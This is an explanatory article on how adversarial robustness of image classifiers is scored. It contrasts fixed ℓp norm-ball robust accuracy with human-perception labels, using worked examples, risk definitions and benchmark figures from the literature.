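# Whether Robust Classifiers Should Be Judged by Human Perception or by a Fixed Norm Ball

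## How robustness is scored, and where people and the score disagree

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "deer". Researchers usually score a classifier's robustness by altering test images within a fixed numerical distance and counting every change of answer as a failure. This rule assumes that such small alterations don't change what the image shows. But people sometimes see a different animal in the altered image, and a classifier that returns the new animal's label is still marked wrong. Researchers disagree about whether numerical distance or human perception should determine what counts as a failure.

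### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue), and each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The classifier, now nearly always a neural network, uses these numbers to compute a score for every label on its list and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal settings, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of labelled images.

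Most experiments on robustness use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The usual version of ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers commonly process them at 224 by 224 pixels.

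Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make accurate networks misclassify images by changing them in ways a viewer could hardly see. They picked a wrong label and searched by computer for the smallest change that would produce it. In one set of examples, a well-known ImageNet classifier labeled every altered photograph "ostrich". Random changes were far less effective. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while deliberately chosen changes less than a tenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

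Szegedy and colleagues named these images adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, so the definition needs a standard for "wrong". The 2013 paper assumed that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", which makes the original label, the one the image had before it was altered, the right answer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same assumption in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, where the classifier mislabels the altered image but "humans still recognize it as part of the original class". The human label is the one people give the altered image, and it matches the original label as long as the assumption holds.

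### Measuring the size of a change

To put a limit on "small", researchers subtract the original image from the altered one, number by number, and reduce the differences to a single figure called a norm. Three norms are common. The ℓ0 norm is the count of numbers that changed, though mathematicians do not class it as a true norm. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

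Take a grey image of four pixels with the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and alter it in three ways:

| Altered image | Change to each pixel | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103, 150, 196, 50 | +3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 104, 154, 196, 46 | +4, +4, −4, −4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 100, 210, 200, 50 | 0, +60, 0, 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

The alteration in the bottom row is the smallest under ℓ0 but by far the largest under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The alterations in the upper two rows have the same ℓ∞ size, although one changes twice as many pixels as the other. None of these norms depends on where the changes fall in the image, so the same pixel changes have the same size whether they form a line or scattered specks.

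In practice, researchers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and a change of 4 steps becomes 4/255, or about 0.016. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given image, and that distance is the ball's radius, ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with the already customary radii of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet.

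Papers throughout the literature use a radius of 8/255, which lets an attacker change a colour channel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values (32 × 32 pixels, three channels each), and the attacker can change them all at once and independently. With 17 possible settings per value, the ball around a single image contains about 10^3,780 images, or somewhat fewer if some values are close to 0 or 255.

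The usual ℓ2 ball, with a radius of 0.5, has a different shape. Within it, an attacker can change one value by 127 steps if nearly all the others stay the same, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. The ℓ∞ limit permits changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps, but that amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. A classifier can therefore be robust within one ball but not the other. *Robust* means little without a stated norm and radius, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes both part of the specification.

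### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share on which it still returns the original label after the worst alteration that the norm ball allows:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right]$$

Here *x* is a test image, *y* its original label, *f* the classifier and *δ* the alteration. The term in braces is 1 if the classifier returns *y* for the altered image and 0 otherwise. The minimum takes the worst case, so an image scores 1 only if the classifier returns *y* for every alteration in the ball. 𝔼 is the average over images. An image that the classifier misclassifies unaltered scores 0, because the ball includes *δ* = 0.

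Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the same idea into a goal for training, known as the min-max formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

*L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the label *y*, and *θ* stands for the parameters. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted alteration that increases the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In both formulas the image changes from *x* to *x + δ* while *y* stays the same, and nobody checks whether *y* still describes the altered image. Mądry and colleagues meant the permitted alterations to capture perceptual similarity, and they left fuller notions of it to later research.

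No one can try every image in a ball, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is intractable in general for ℓp balls (the family that includes the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls), so researchers run attacks instead. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the loss responds to each value in the image, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, two of them versions of PGD, with all settings fixed beforehand. A classifier passes on an image only if it withstands all four.

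Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may always turn up. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that the ImageNet classifier Swin-L had a clean accuracy of 79.7% on a sample of 1,000 images. At radius 4/255, its accuracy was 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack lowered that bound to 62.3%.

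Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a norm ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For 87% of the test images, no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.4 can move the classifier off the original label.

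The most widely used way to raise the score is adversarial training, in which the trainer generates new attacks on the training images throughout training and teaches the classifier to give the attacked images their original labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked each training image with ten PGD steps of 2/255 inside the usual ball of 8/255. Their best classifier ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. A classifier with ordinary training had 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The second-ranked classifier had initially scored higher than the leader, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Average robust accuracy was much lower, at 53.44%, across the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers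 that Bunzel (2026) took from the same leaderboard in *VanillaBench*.

### When people relabel the image

A critic who objects that "people classify the altered image differently" may mean that people disagree with the classifier. That is an ordinary adversarial example, and everyone agrees that the classifier has failed. The critic may instead mean that people no longer agree with the original label. This calls the score itself into question, because the score compares the classifier's answer with that label.

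Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image of a horse that AutoAttack changed enough, within the 8/255 limit, that people disagreed with the label "horse". Suppose people shown such an image can answer "horse", "deer" or "can't tell", and the classifier can answer "horse", "deer" or "frog". Each cell below shows how the classifier's answer is scored, first against the original label and then against the human label.

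| | Classifier returns "horse" | Classifier returns "deer" | Classifier returns "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see a horse | original: right; human: right | original: wrong; human: wrong | original: wrong; human: wrong |
| People see a deer | **original: right; human: wrong** | **original: wrong; human: right** | original: wrong; human: wrong |
| People cannot tell | original: right; human: no verdict | original: wrong; human: no verdict | original: wrong; human: no verdict |

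As long as people still see a horse, the choice of standard makes no difference. If the classifier returns "deer" or "frog", it has changed its answer even though the human label has not. This is a sensitivity failure, the fault the scoring method was designed to catch.

People and robust accuracy disagree in the two bold cells, where people see a deer. If the classifier also returns "deer", its answer counts as a failure under robust accuracy, although it matches what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images deceptive. If the classifier returns "horse", its answer counts as a success, although the human label has changed and the classifier's answer has not. This is an invariance failure. Tramèr and colleagues give an MNIST example in which changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5 to human eyes, but overly invariant classifiers still return "3". If the altered image lies inside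 the certified ball, a certificate guarantees the answer that people would call wrong.

When people cannot tell what an image shows, a classifier can still be scored against the original label but not against a human one. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images ambiguous. They group ambiguous and deceptive images together as invalid, meaning that people no longer see the original class in them. It is less settled how to treat a classifier that confidently returns "horse" for an ambiguous image. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, counts this as a fault in its own right and builds images to cause it, using changes far larger than the usual radii allow. Tramèr and colleagues exclude images that people cannot label from their definition of an invariance failure.

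Disagreements between the original labels and the human labels can offset each other in the total score, so comparing totals can hide them. Imagine 100 attacked images of horses. People still see a horse in 88 of them, and the classifier returns "horse" for 70 of those. People see a deer in the other 12, for which the classifier returns "deer" 7 times and "horse" 5 times. The classifier is right 75 times by the original labels and 77 times by the human labels. The scores differ by only two points, but the two sets of labels give opposite verdicts on 12 images.

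The usual procedure also doesn't expose the two kinds of disagreement equally. An attack such as PGD or AutoAttack searches for a change to the image that makes the classifier answer something other than "horse". This search can produce a deceptive image, which a researcher will find when inspecting the successful attacks. But if people see a deer and the classifier still returns "horse", the image is recorded as a failed attack, and researchers have no reason to look at it. Finding such images requires a search for changes that alter what people see while keeping the classifier's answer the same.

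## Which label the classifier's answer should be compared with

To score a classifier on an attacked image, a researcher has to compare its answer with another label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts earlier work by which of three labels it used: the classifier's answer before the alteration, the true class of the original image, or the true class of the altered image. Papers use the word "robustness" for all three. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that this confusion produces claims that look contradictory but are not.

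### Three definitions of a successful attack

Let *x* be the original input, *x′* the altered one and *h* the classifier. Let *c* be the function that gives the true class of every input, whatever standard of truth one accepts. An attack succeeds under each definition as follows:

- **Prediction change:** *h*(*x′*) differs from *h*(*x*), the classifier's earlier answer.
- **Corrupted instance:** *h*(*x′*) differs from *c*(*x*), the true class of the original.
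- **Error region:** *h*(*x′*) differs from *c*(*x′*), the true class of the altered input.

The risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one successful attack inside its ball, *B*ε(*x*):

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Risk}^{PC}_{\varepsilon}(h) &= \Pr_x\left[\exists x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x') \neq h(x)\right]\\
\text{Risk}^{CI}_{\varepsilon}(h,c) &= \Pr_x\left[\exists x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x') \neq c(x)\right]\\
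\text{Risk}^{ER}_{\varepsilon}(h,c) &= \Pr_x\left[\exists x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x') \neq c(x')\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Under the error-region definition, an attacker succeeds by moving an input into the set where the classifier *h* disagrees with the true labeling *c*. Diochnos and colleagues named a second definition "corrupted instance" because the classifier must recover the original input's label from a corrupted copy. Robust accuracy, the usual score, is one minus the corrupted-instance risk. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper used a third definition, prediction change, which compares the classifier's answers on the original and altered inputs.

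Take a photograph of a horse, so that *c*(*x*) is "horse". The table shows which alterations succeed as attacks.

| Answer before | Answer after | True class after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | deer | horse | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| horse | deer | deer | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| horse | horse | deer | fails | fails | succeeds |
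| frog | frog | horse | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| frog | horse | horse | succeeds | fails | fails |

If *c* stands for what people see, the error-region column matches human judgment of each altered image. It counts invariance failures as errors, but not answers that correctly follow the change. Prediction change also counts an alteration as a successful attack when it corrects the classifier's mistake, such as from "frog" to "horse".

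Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions that together make all three risks equal. Initial correctness means that the classifier labels every unaltered input correctly, so *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*). Truth proximity means that the true class stays the same throughout the ball, so *c*(*x′*) = *c*(*x*). Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance formula equivalent to the error-region formula, and initial correctness alone makes it equivalent to the prediction-change formula.

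A researcher can check initial correctness on a test set, because both labels are available, and can set misclassified images aside. Truth proximity, which Szegedy and colleagues assumed, is much harder to check because doing so requires labels for images that no one has labelled.

This difficulty explains much of the original label's popularity. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the error-region definition as typically not measurable because altered inputs lack labels, and adopts the corrupted-instance definition, which uses the original label. Liu does so for the same reason. A researcher who uses the original label needs only that label and the classifier's output. The prediction-change definition needs no labels, but it gives a perfect score to a classifier that returns "horse" for every image. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded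 due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets aside pure consistency as a measure of robustness for this reason.

Diochnos and colleagues accept the original label as an approximation when *c*(*x′*) is unknown, but they object to treating it as the definition. The distinction matters here because convenience is a reason to measure one thing in place of another, but it doesn't affect whether a classifier that returns "deer" for a picture of a deer has made a mistake.

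### A perfect classifier that fails on 10% of inputs

A one-dimensional example shows how much the definitions can differ. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each number's true class is its sign. An attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1. Suppose the classifier returns the correct sign for every number.

The attacker shifts the input 0.04 to −0.02. The classifier's answer changes from "positive" to "negative", which counts as a failure under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But −0.02 is negative, so the answer is correct under the error-region definition. The attacker can push any input between −0.1 and 0.1 across zero. That interval has length 0.2 out of a total of 2, so the perfect classifier fails on 10% of inputs under the first two definitions and on none under the error-region definition.

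Two imperfect classifiers are useful for comparison. One sets the boundary slightly too high, returning "positive" only above 0.02, and the other returns "positive" for every input.

| Classifier | Error on unaltered inputs | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Boundary at 0.02 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 55% |

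Corrupted-instance risk does not distinguish the perfect classifier from the one with the misplaced boundary. Error-region risk does, but it penalises small errors heavily. The misplaced boundary causes mistakes only between 0 and 0.02, but the attacker can reach that zone from anywhere between −0.1 and 0.12. Moving the boundary closer to zero lowers the risk towards 10%, but the risk reaches zero only when the boundary is exactly right. Real classifiers always make some mistakes, so they cannot count on the zero risk that this definition gives a perfect classifier. The effect grows in high dimensions. For inputs distributed uniformly over 10,000-bit strings, Diochnos and colleagues prove that changing about 117 bits is enough to raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%.

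### What each risk favours as the radius grows

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies the same quantities under more descriptive names. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is the corrupted-instance risk, where the classifier must return *c*(*x*) throughout the ball to avoid failure. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is the error-region risk, where the classifier must match *c* at every point of the ball.

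A perfect classifier can have positive constant-in-the-ball risk because the true class may change somewhere inside the ball, and a classifier that matches it everywhere must then change its answer too. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case, the parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is odd or even. Flipping the bit in any one of those positions changes the label. So even when the parity function defines the true class, it has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% against an attacker who can flip a single bit.

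A classifier that always returns the same answer can score better than the true rule if answers on altered inputs are compared with the original labels. Gourdeau (2023) proves this in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* for rules that return 1 only when certain bits are all 1. With three such bits and all strings equally likely, one string in eight has the true label 1, and an attacker can change that label by flipping any of the three bits. Another three strings in eight are one flip away from the label 1. The true rule therefore fails on half of all strings, while a classifier that always returns 0 fails only on the one in eight whose label is 1.

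The same reversal occurs on the number line. The perfect classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk equals the radius, up to a radius of 1, while the risk of always returning "positive" stays at 50%. The constant classifier therefore has the lower risk once the radius exceeds 0.5. At a radius of 2, the ball covers every input, and the perfect classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk is 100%. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is still zero, whereas the constant classifier's is 100% because the attacker can reach a negative number from any input. Gourdeau concludes that, as the ball grows to cover the whole space, minimising constant-in-the-ball risk leads to a constant function, while minimising exact-in-the-ball risk leads to the true function.

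This limiting case shows that the original label can be a good reference only while the ball is small compared with the gaps between classes. It does not by itself discredit the usual radii, since no one proposes using a ball that covers every image. Gourdeau and colleagues state the size requirement geometrically: a classifier can reach zero constant-in-the-ball risk only if the balls around inputs of one class do not overlap the balls around inputs of another.

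Even when the classes are separated in the data, a perturbation within the ball can change an input's true class. Suppose inputs on the number line lie only below −0.2 or above 0.2, but the true class changes from negative to positive at 0.15. A classifier that switches at 0 has zero constant-in-the-ball risk at radius 0.1. But an attacker can move 0.22 to 0.13, where the true class is negative and the classifier still returns positive. Only the exact-in-the-ball risk counts this invariance failure.

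Gourdeau suggests that the separation assumption generally holds for CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs look quite different, but is less safe for MNIST, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. The altered horse from Bartoldson and colleagues shows why separation is not enough. Even if photographs of horses and deer are far apart in pixel distance, a much smaller change to a horse photograph can stop people from seeing a horse.

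Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball risk because they want an attacker's power to come from making the classifier's answer differ from the truth. They acknowledge that a learner then needs to know the true class of inputs outside its sample, and prove that learning under this definition is often impossible without further assumptions. In her later thesis, Gourdeau concludes that the choice of risk should depend on the problem.

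### Asking an oracle whether the class has changed

Another response is to write truth proximity into the definition of an attack, so that an alteration counts only if the true class survives it. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, did this with an oracle, a process that produces the correct labels for a task. For image classification, their oracle is often a group of human annotators. An altered input *x′* is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

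$$h(x') \neq h(x), \qquad c(x') = c(x), \qquad d_c(x, x') < \delta$$

Here *c* is the oracle's label and *d*c is a distance measured in the features the oracle uses. A person reading a handwritten 0 ignores the background pixels, so a change to the background can be large in a pixel norm but close to zero in *d*c. The definition therefore replaces both the norm ball and the original label. But nobody has a formula for *d*c when the oracle is a person. Wang and colleagues also assume an oracle without noise, so the definition does not cover images that people cannot identify.

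The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) takes the truth to be how a human would classify the image and adds a label for "nonrelevant" inputs. If the task is to tell pandas from wombats, a picture of noise is nonrelevant, and changing an image into noise does not create an adversarial example. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay unchanged, and notes that a classifier that always gives the true label therefore has no adversarial examples.

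In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) used a similar definition to re-examine other researchers' finding that accuracy and robustness must sometimes conflict. They traced the conflict to the use of the original label. If two nearby inputs belong to different classes, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, and the usual score penalises it for doing so. Suggala and colleagues instead counted an attack only when the classifier is right about *x*, a reference such as human vision puts *x* and *x′* in the same class, and the classifier is wrong about *x′*. They proved that minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of the risk of such attacks yields a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error, provided that the reference also has the lowest possible error.

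The same result holds for the original label if the chance of drawing an input within ε of a point of another class is zero. This margin condition is the probabilistic form of truth proximity. In the number-line example that chance is 10%, so the condition fails there. The theorem covers an ideal learner that can choose any function, so it does not show that a real network would avoid the conflict.

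Definitions that require the true class to stay fixed also do not count invariance failures as attacks, because the true class changes in those failures. Under these definitions, a classifier that gives every input the same label has no adversarial examples, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suggala and colleagues deal with the constant classifier by adding ordinary error to the total, but that term covers only unaltered inputs. Of the definitions so far, only the error-region one penalises both sensitivity failures and invariance failures.

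Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, carried the error-region idea into training. They let the truth be a set of probabilities, *p*(*y*|*x*), so that an image can be 70% likely to be a horse. The usual training error compares the classifier's probabilities at *x′* with the true probabilities at *x*. Under that error, the true probabilities themselves are generally not the best possible classifier, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox. Their replacement, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), uses the true probabilities at *x′*:

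$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(y|x),\, q(y|x')\big)\right], \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(y|x'),\, q(y|x')\big)\right]$$

*D* is a distance between two sets of probabilities and *q* is the classifier's output. No one knows *p*(*y*|*x′*) for real images, so Pang and colleagues related the two errors through a constant:

$$\left|R_{\text{usual}} - C\right| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(y|x),\, p(y|x')\big)\right]$$

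*C* measures how much the truth changes within the ball. If truth proximity holds, *C* is zero and the two errors are the same. Otherwise, a classifier that pushes the usual error below *C* must be moving away from the truth. In a one-dimensional test where *C* was about 0.12, both errors fell together until the usual error reached about *C*. The SCORE error then started to rise while the usual error kept falling. No one can calculate *C* precisely for real images, so a researcher who sees robust accuracy improve cannot tell from that alone whether the usual error has fallen below *C*.

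Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, keep the label constant and adjust the size of the ball for each input. They require a classifier to keep its answer constant around *x* only as far as the best possible classifier would. On the number line, the input 0.04 would get a ball of radius 0.04, and the perfect classifier would have no failures. To estimate suitable radii from data, they measure the distance from each example to the nearest one with a different label and use at most half of it. This prevents balls of different classes from overlapping but, as with all separation arguments, the distance from a horse to the nearest labelled deer doesn't directly show where an altered horse stops looking like a horse.

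### When the label belongs to the object

All these corrections assume that altering an image can alter its true class. The best argument for keeping the original label is that the true class depends on the scene photographed, which altering the image doesn't change. Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign, and the classifier's job is to identify the sign at the junction. If an attacker alters the picture before it reaches the classifier, the sign at the junction is still a stop sign, so "stop" remains the right answer even if everyone who looks at the altered picture sees a speed limit. Truth proximity therefore holds at any radius, and the corrupted-instance definition is correct.

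On this view, the 10% failure rate in the number-line example reflects real errors. Suppose the numbers are the positions of real objects and the attacker can distort each reading by up to 0.1. A reading of −0.02 may come from an object at −0.02 or one at 0.04, and the classifier must give the same answer for both. The 10% is the share of objects that the attacker can make the classifier get wrong.

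No classifier can reduce that share. Each position *x* between 0 and 0.2 has the opposite class from position *x* − 0.2, and the attacker can make both objects produce the reading *x* − 0.1. Whatever the classifier returns for that reading is wrong for one of them. So at least half of the positions between −0.2 and 0.2 are vulnerable, which is at least 10% of all positions. Comparing the classifier's answer with the original label therefore measures the danger correctly, but some of that danger comes from lost information rather than a fault in the classifier.

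The argument is sound for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't fully justify the usual practice. Robust accuracy counts only the tampered copy of each picture, while a classifier in use also receives genuine pictures. If one in a thousand pictures that look like a deer to everyone is really a tampered horse, "deer" is the right answer for the other 999. A classifier that returns "horse" deserves credit only if it has found some trace of the horse that people miss. If it has failed to respond to the features of a deer, it will be wrong about real deer too.

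Other tasks have no separate object behind the input. A website that screens uploads for pictures of weapons should classify each picture by what it shows. If someone edits a harmless photograph until viewers see a gun, the system should flag it, regardless of the original photograph's label. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in computer security, in which a classifier judges whether a PDF file is malicious. The oracle is a virtual machine that opens the file and monitors what happens. If an attacker's edits disable the malicious code, the correct label for the edited file is "benign". The virtual machine can check *c*(*x′*) automatically, so there is no need to fall back on the original label.

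The correct label for an altered image can depend on the task. If a forger changes a 3 to a 5 in a scanned cheque, the bank still wants the 3 the customer wrote, but an archivist transcribing the altered scan wants the 5. Datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 come with labels but no stated purpose, so we cannot tell from the data alone whether a classifier should give an altered image its original label or the one that matches how it now looks.

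*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) studies whether people can fall for adversarial examples. If a mistake meant a departure from human judgement, people could never make one, so the paper defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. It compares vision with a task that has an objective answer. When a classifier has to decide whether a number is prime, we want the correct answer, not the one that hurried people would give.

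For images, Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the clean image, and they assume that their small changes do not alter the true class. They admit that the comparison with prime numbers is limited, because an altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any natural scene, and they find it "philosophically difficult to define the real object class" of an image that is not a picture of a real object. The stop-sign argument resolves this difficulty when the camera photographed a real sign and the task is to identify that sign. Elsayed and colleagues instead chose changes small enough that a person with unlimited time would still recognise the original class, which makes unhurried human judgement the test of whether the original label still applies.

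## The case for a fixed norm ball

Researchers may want to score classifiers within a fixed norm ball even if they accept that altering an image sometimes changes its true class. Anyone can repeat the test, mathematicians can prove results about it, and many published classifiers already have scores on the same scale. The most important argument is one of principle, that a classifier that fails on changes nobody can see isn't robust by any standard, including human judgement, though this holds only for small radii.

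### A test that anyone can repeat

A researcher can check that an attack is within the rules just by comparing the size of the change with ε, without anyone looking at the images. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around this simplicity. Researchers can load a classifier and attack it with the leaderboard's settings in a few lines of code, and the organisers rerun the test on submitted classifiers. A score based on human labels would need new annotation for every classifier, since attacks on different classifiers produce different images.

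Although the rules are exact, the measured score depends on which attacks researchers run. On RobustBench, one CIFAR-10 classifier's score dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers tried a further attack, and another's dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that use randomness, give attackers no gradient to follow or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, to keep AutoAttack reliable. These designs often defeat the standard attacks without making the classifier more robust.

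The accuracy measured under attack is always an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy within a fixed norm ball, because anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the image again. A score that depends on human labels lacks this guarantee, because a second group of annotators may label the same image differently.

Critics answer that researchers chose the setting because it is convenient. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that perturbative attacks are popular because "they can be defined in one short equation" and require no knowledge of the subject. The post discusses a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who looked for a compelling real attack that required an undetectable change and found none. RobustBench explains its choice of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms by calling them "the most studied settings in the literature".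 A field needs some shared test, and an easy one is better than none, but neither ease nor popularity shows whether the test counts the right things as failures.

### Proofs

A norm ball is simple enough that we can sometimes prove a network's answer stays the same everywhere inside it. Suppose a network's score for "horse" exceeds its next-highest score by *m*, and this lead can shrink by at most *L* for each unit of distance from the original image. The answer then cannot change within a radius of *m*/*L*. With a lead of 0.6 and an *L* of 2, the certified radius is 0.3. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this approach to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

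*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses a different method, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If a share *p* of the noisy copies (more than half) come out as "horse", the answer stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 90%, *R* is about 0.64. In practice researchers estimate *p* from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

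Getting proofs of this kind has meant accepting much lower accuracy. One verified classifier on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half as many as the leader. Designs with higher clean accuracy are often built for smaller balls. *LipShiFT* reports 71.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, less than a third of the leaderboard's usual 0.5.

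A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier gives every image in the ball the same label, and people may disagree with that label, as they do with the certified MNIST classifier. Defenders of the ball can reply that nothing can be proved about human judgement, because nobody has a formula for what people see. But if the classifier labels the original image correctly, and people would give every image in the ball that same label, then a certificate guarantees that the classifier agrees with them throughout the ball. Whether people would give every image the same label depends on the radius.

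### A necessary condition, at small radii

Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp changes as "necessary but not sufficient". To see why it is necessary, let *r*(*x*) be the distance from an image *x* to the nearest image that people would not give the same label. If ε is smaller than *r*(*x*), people give the same label to every image in the ball of radius ε around *x*. A classifier that gives any other label within the ball is therefore wrong by the human standard too.

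The argument fails once ε exceeds *r*(*x*). If the ball around an image of a horse contains an image of another class, a classifier that agrees with people on both images loses robust accuracy. If the ball contains only images of horses and images that people cannot identify, a classifier can agree with people whether or not it gives the same answer throughout the ball.

The same reasoning limits the score of a classifier that agrees with people perfectly. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, 60 have a ball containing an image that people would label differently. The perfect classifier changes its label within those 60 balls, so it scores at most 94%. A classifier that scores 97% keeps the original label throughout 970 balls, and at least 30 of those must contain an image on which it disagrees with people. A higher score therefore guarantees more invariance failures once it exceeds 94%,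 while a rising score below that level may or may not come partly from classifiers ignoring real changes.

Advocates usually require the changes to be invisible, which is stricter than the argument needs. A photograph of a horse with a visible smudge still shows a horse, and a classifier should ignore the smudge. Requiring invisibility is a simple and useful safeguard because people who cannot tell two images apart have no grounds for labelling them differently.

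A radius is small enough only if no image in the ball would mislead a person, which is hard to show. Researchers can inspect the images that PGD produces, but PGD selects changes to mislead a classifier, so those images can all look harmless even when others in the ball would mislead a person. Random changes are even weaker evidence, because they are far less effective than chosen ones even against networks.

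### Where 8/255 and 4/255 came from

Croce and colleagues took their radii from earlier papers. They write that those papers chose the radii so that "the true label should stay the same" for every ordinary input within the ball. This is an aim, and making sure the radii meet it would require searching each ball for images that people would label differently.

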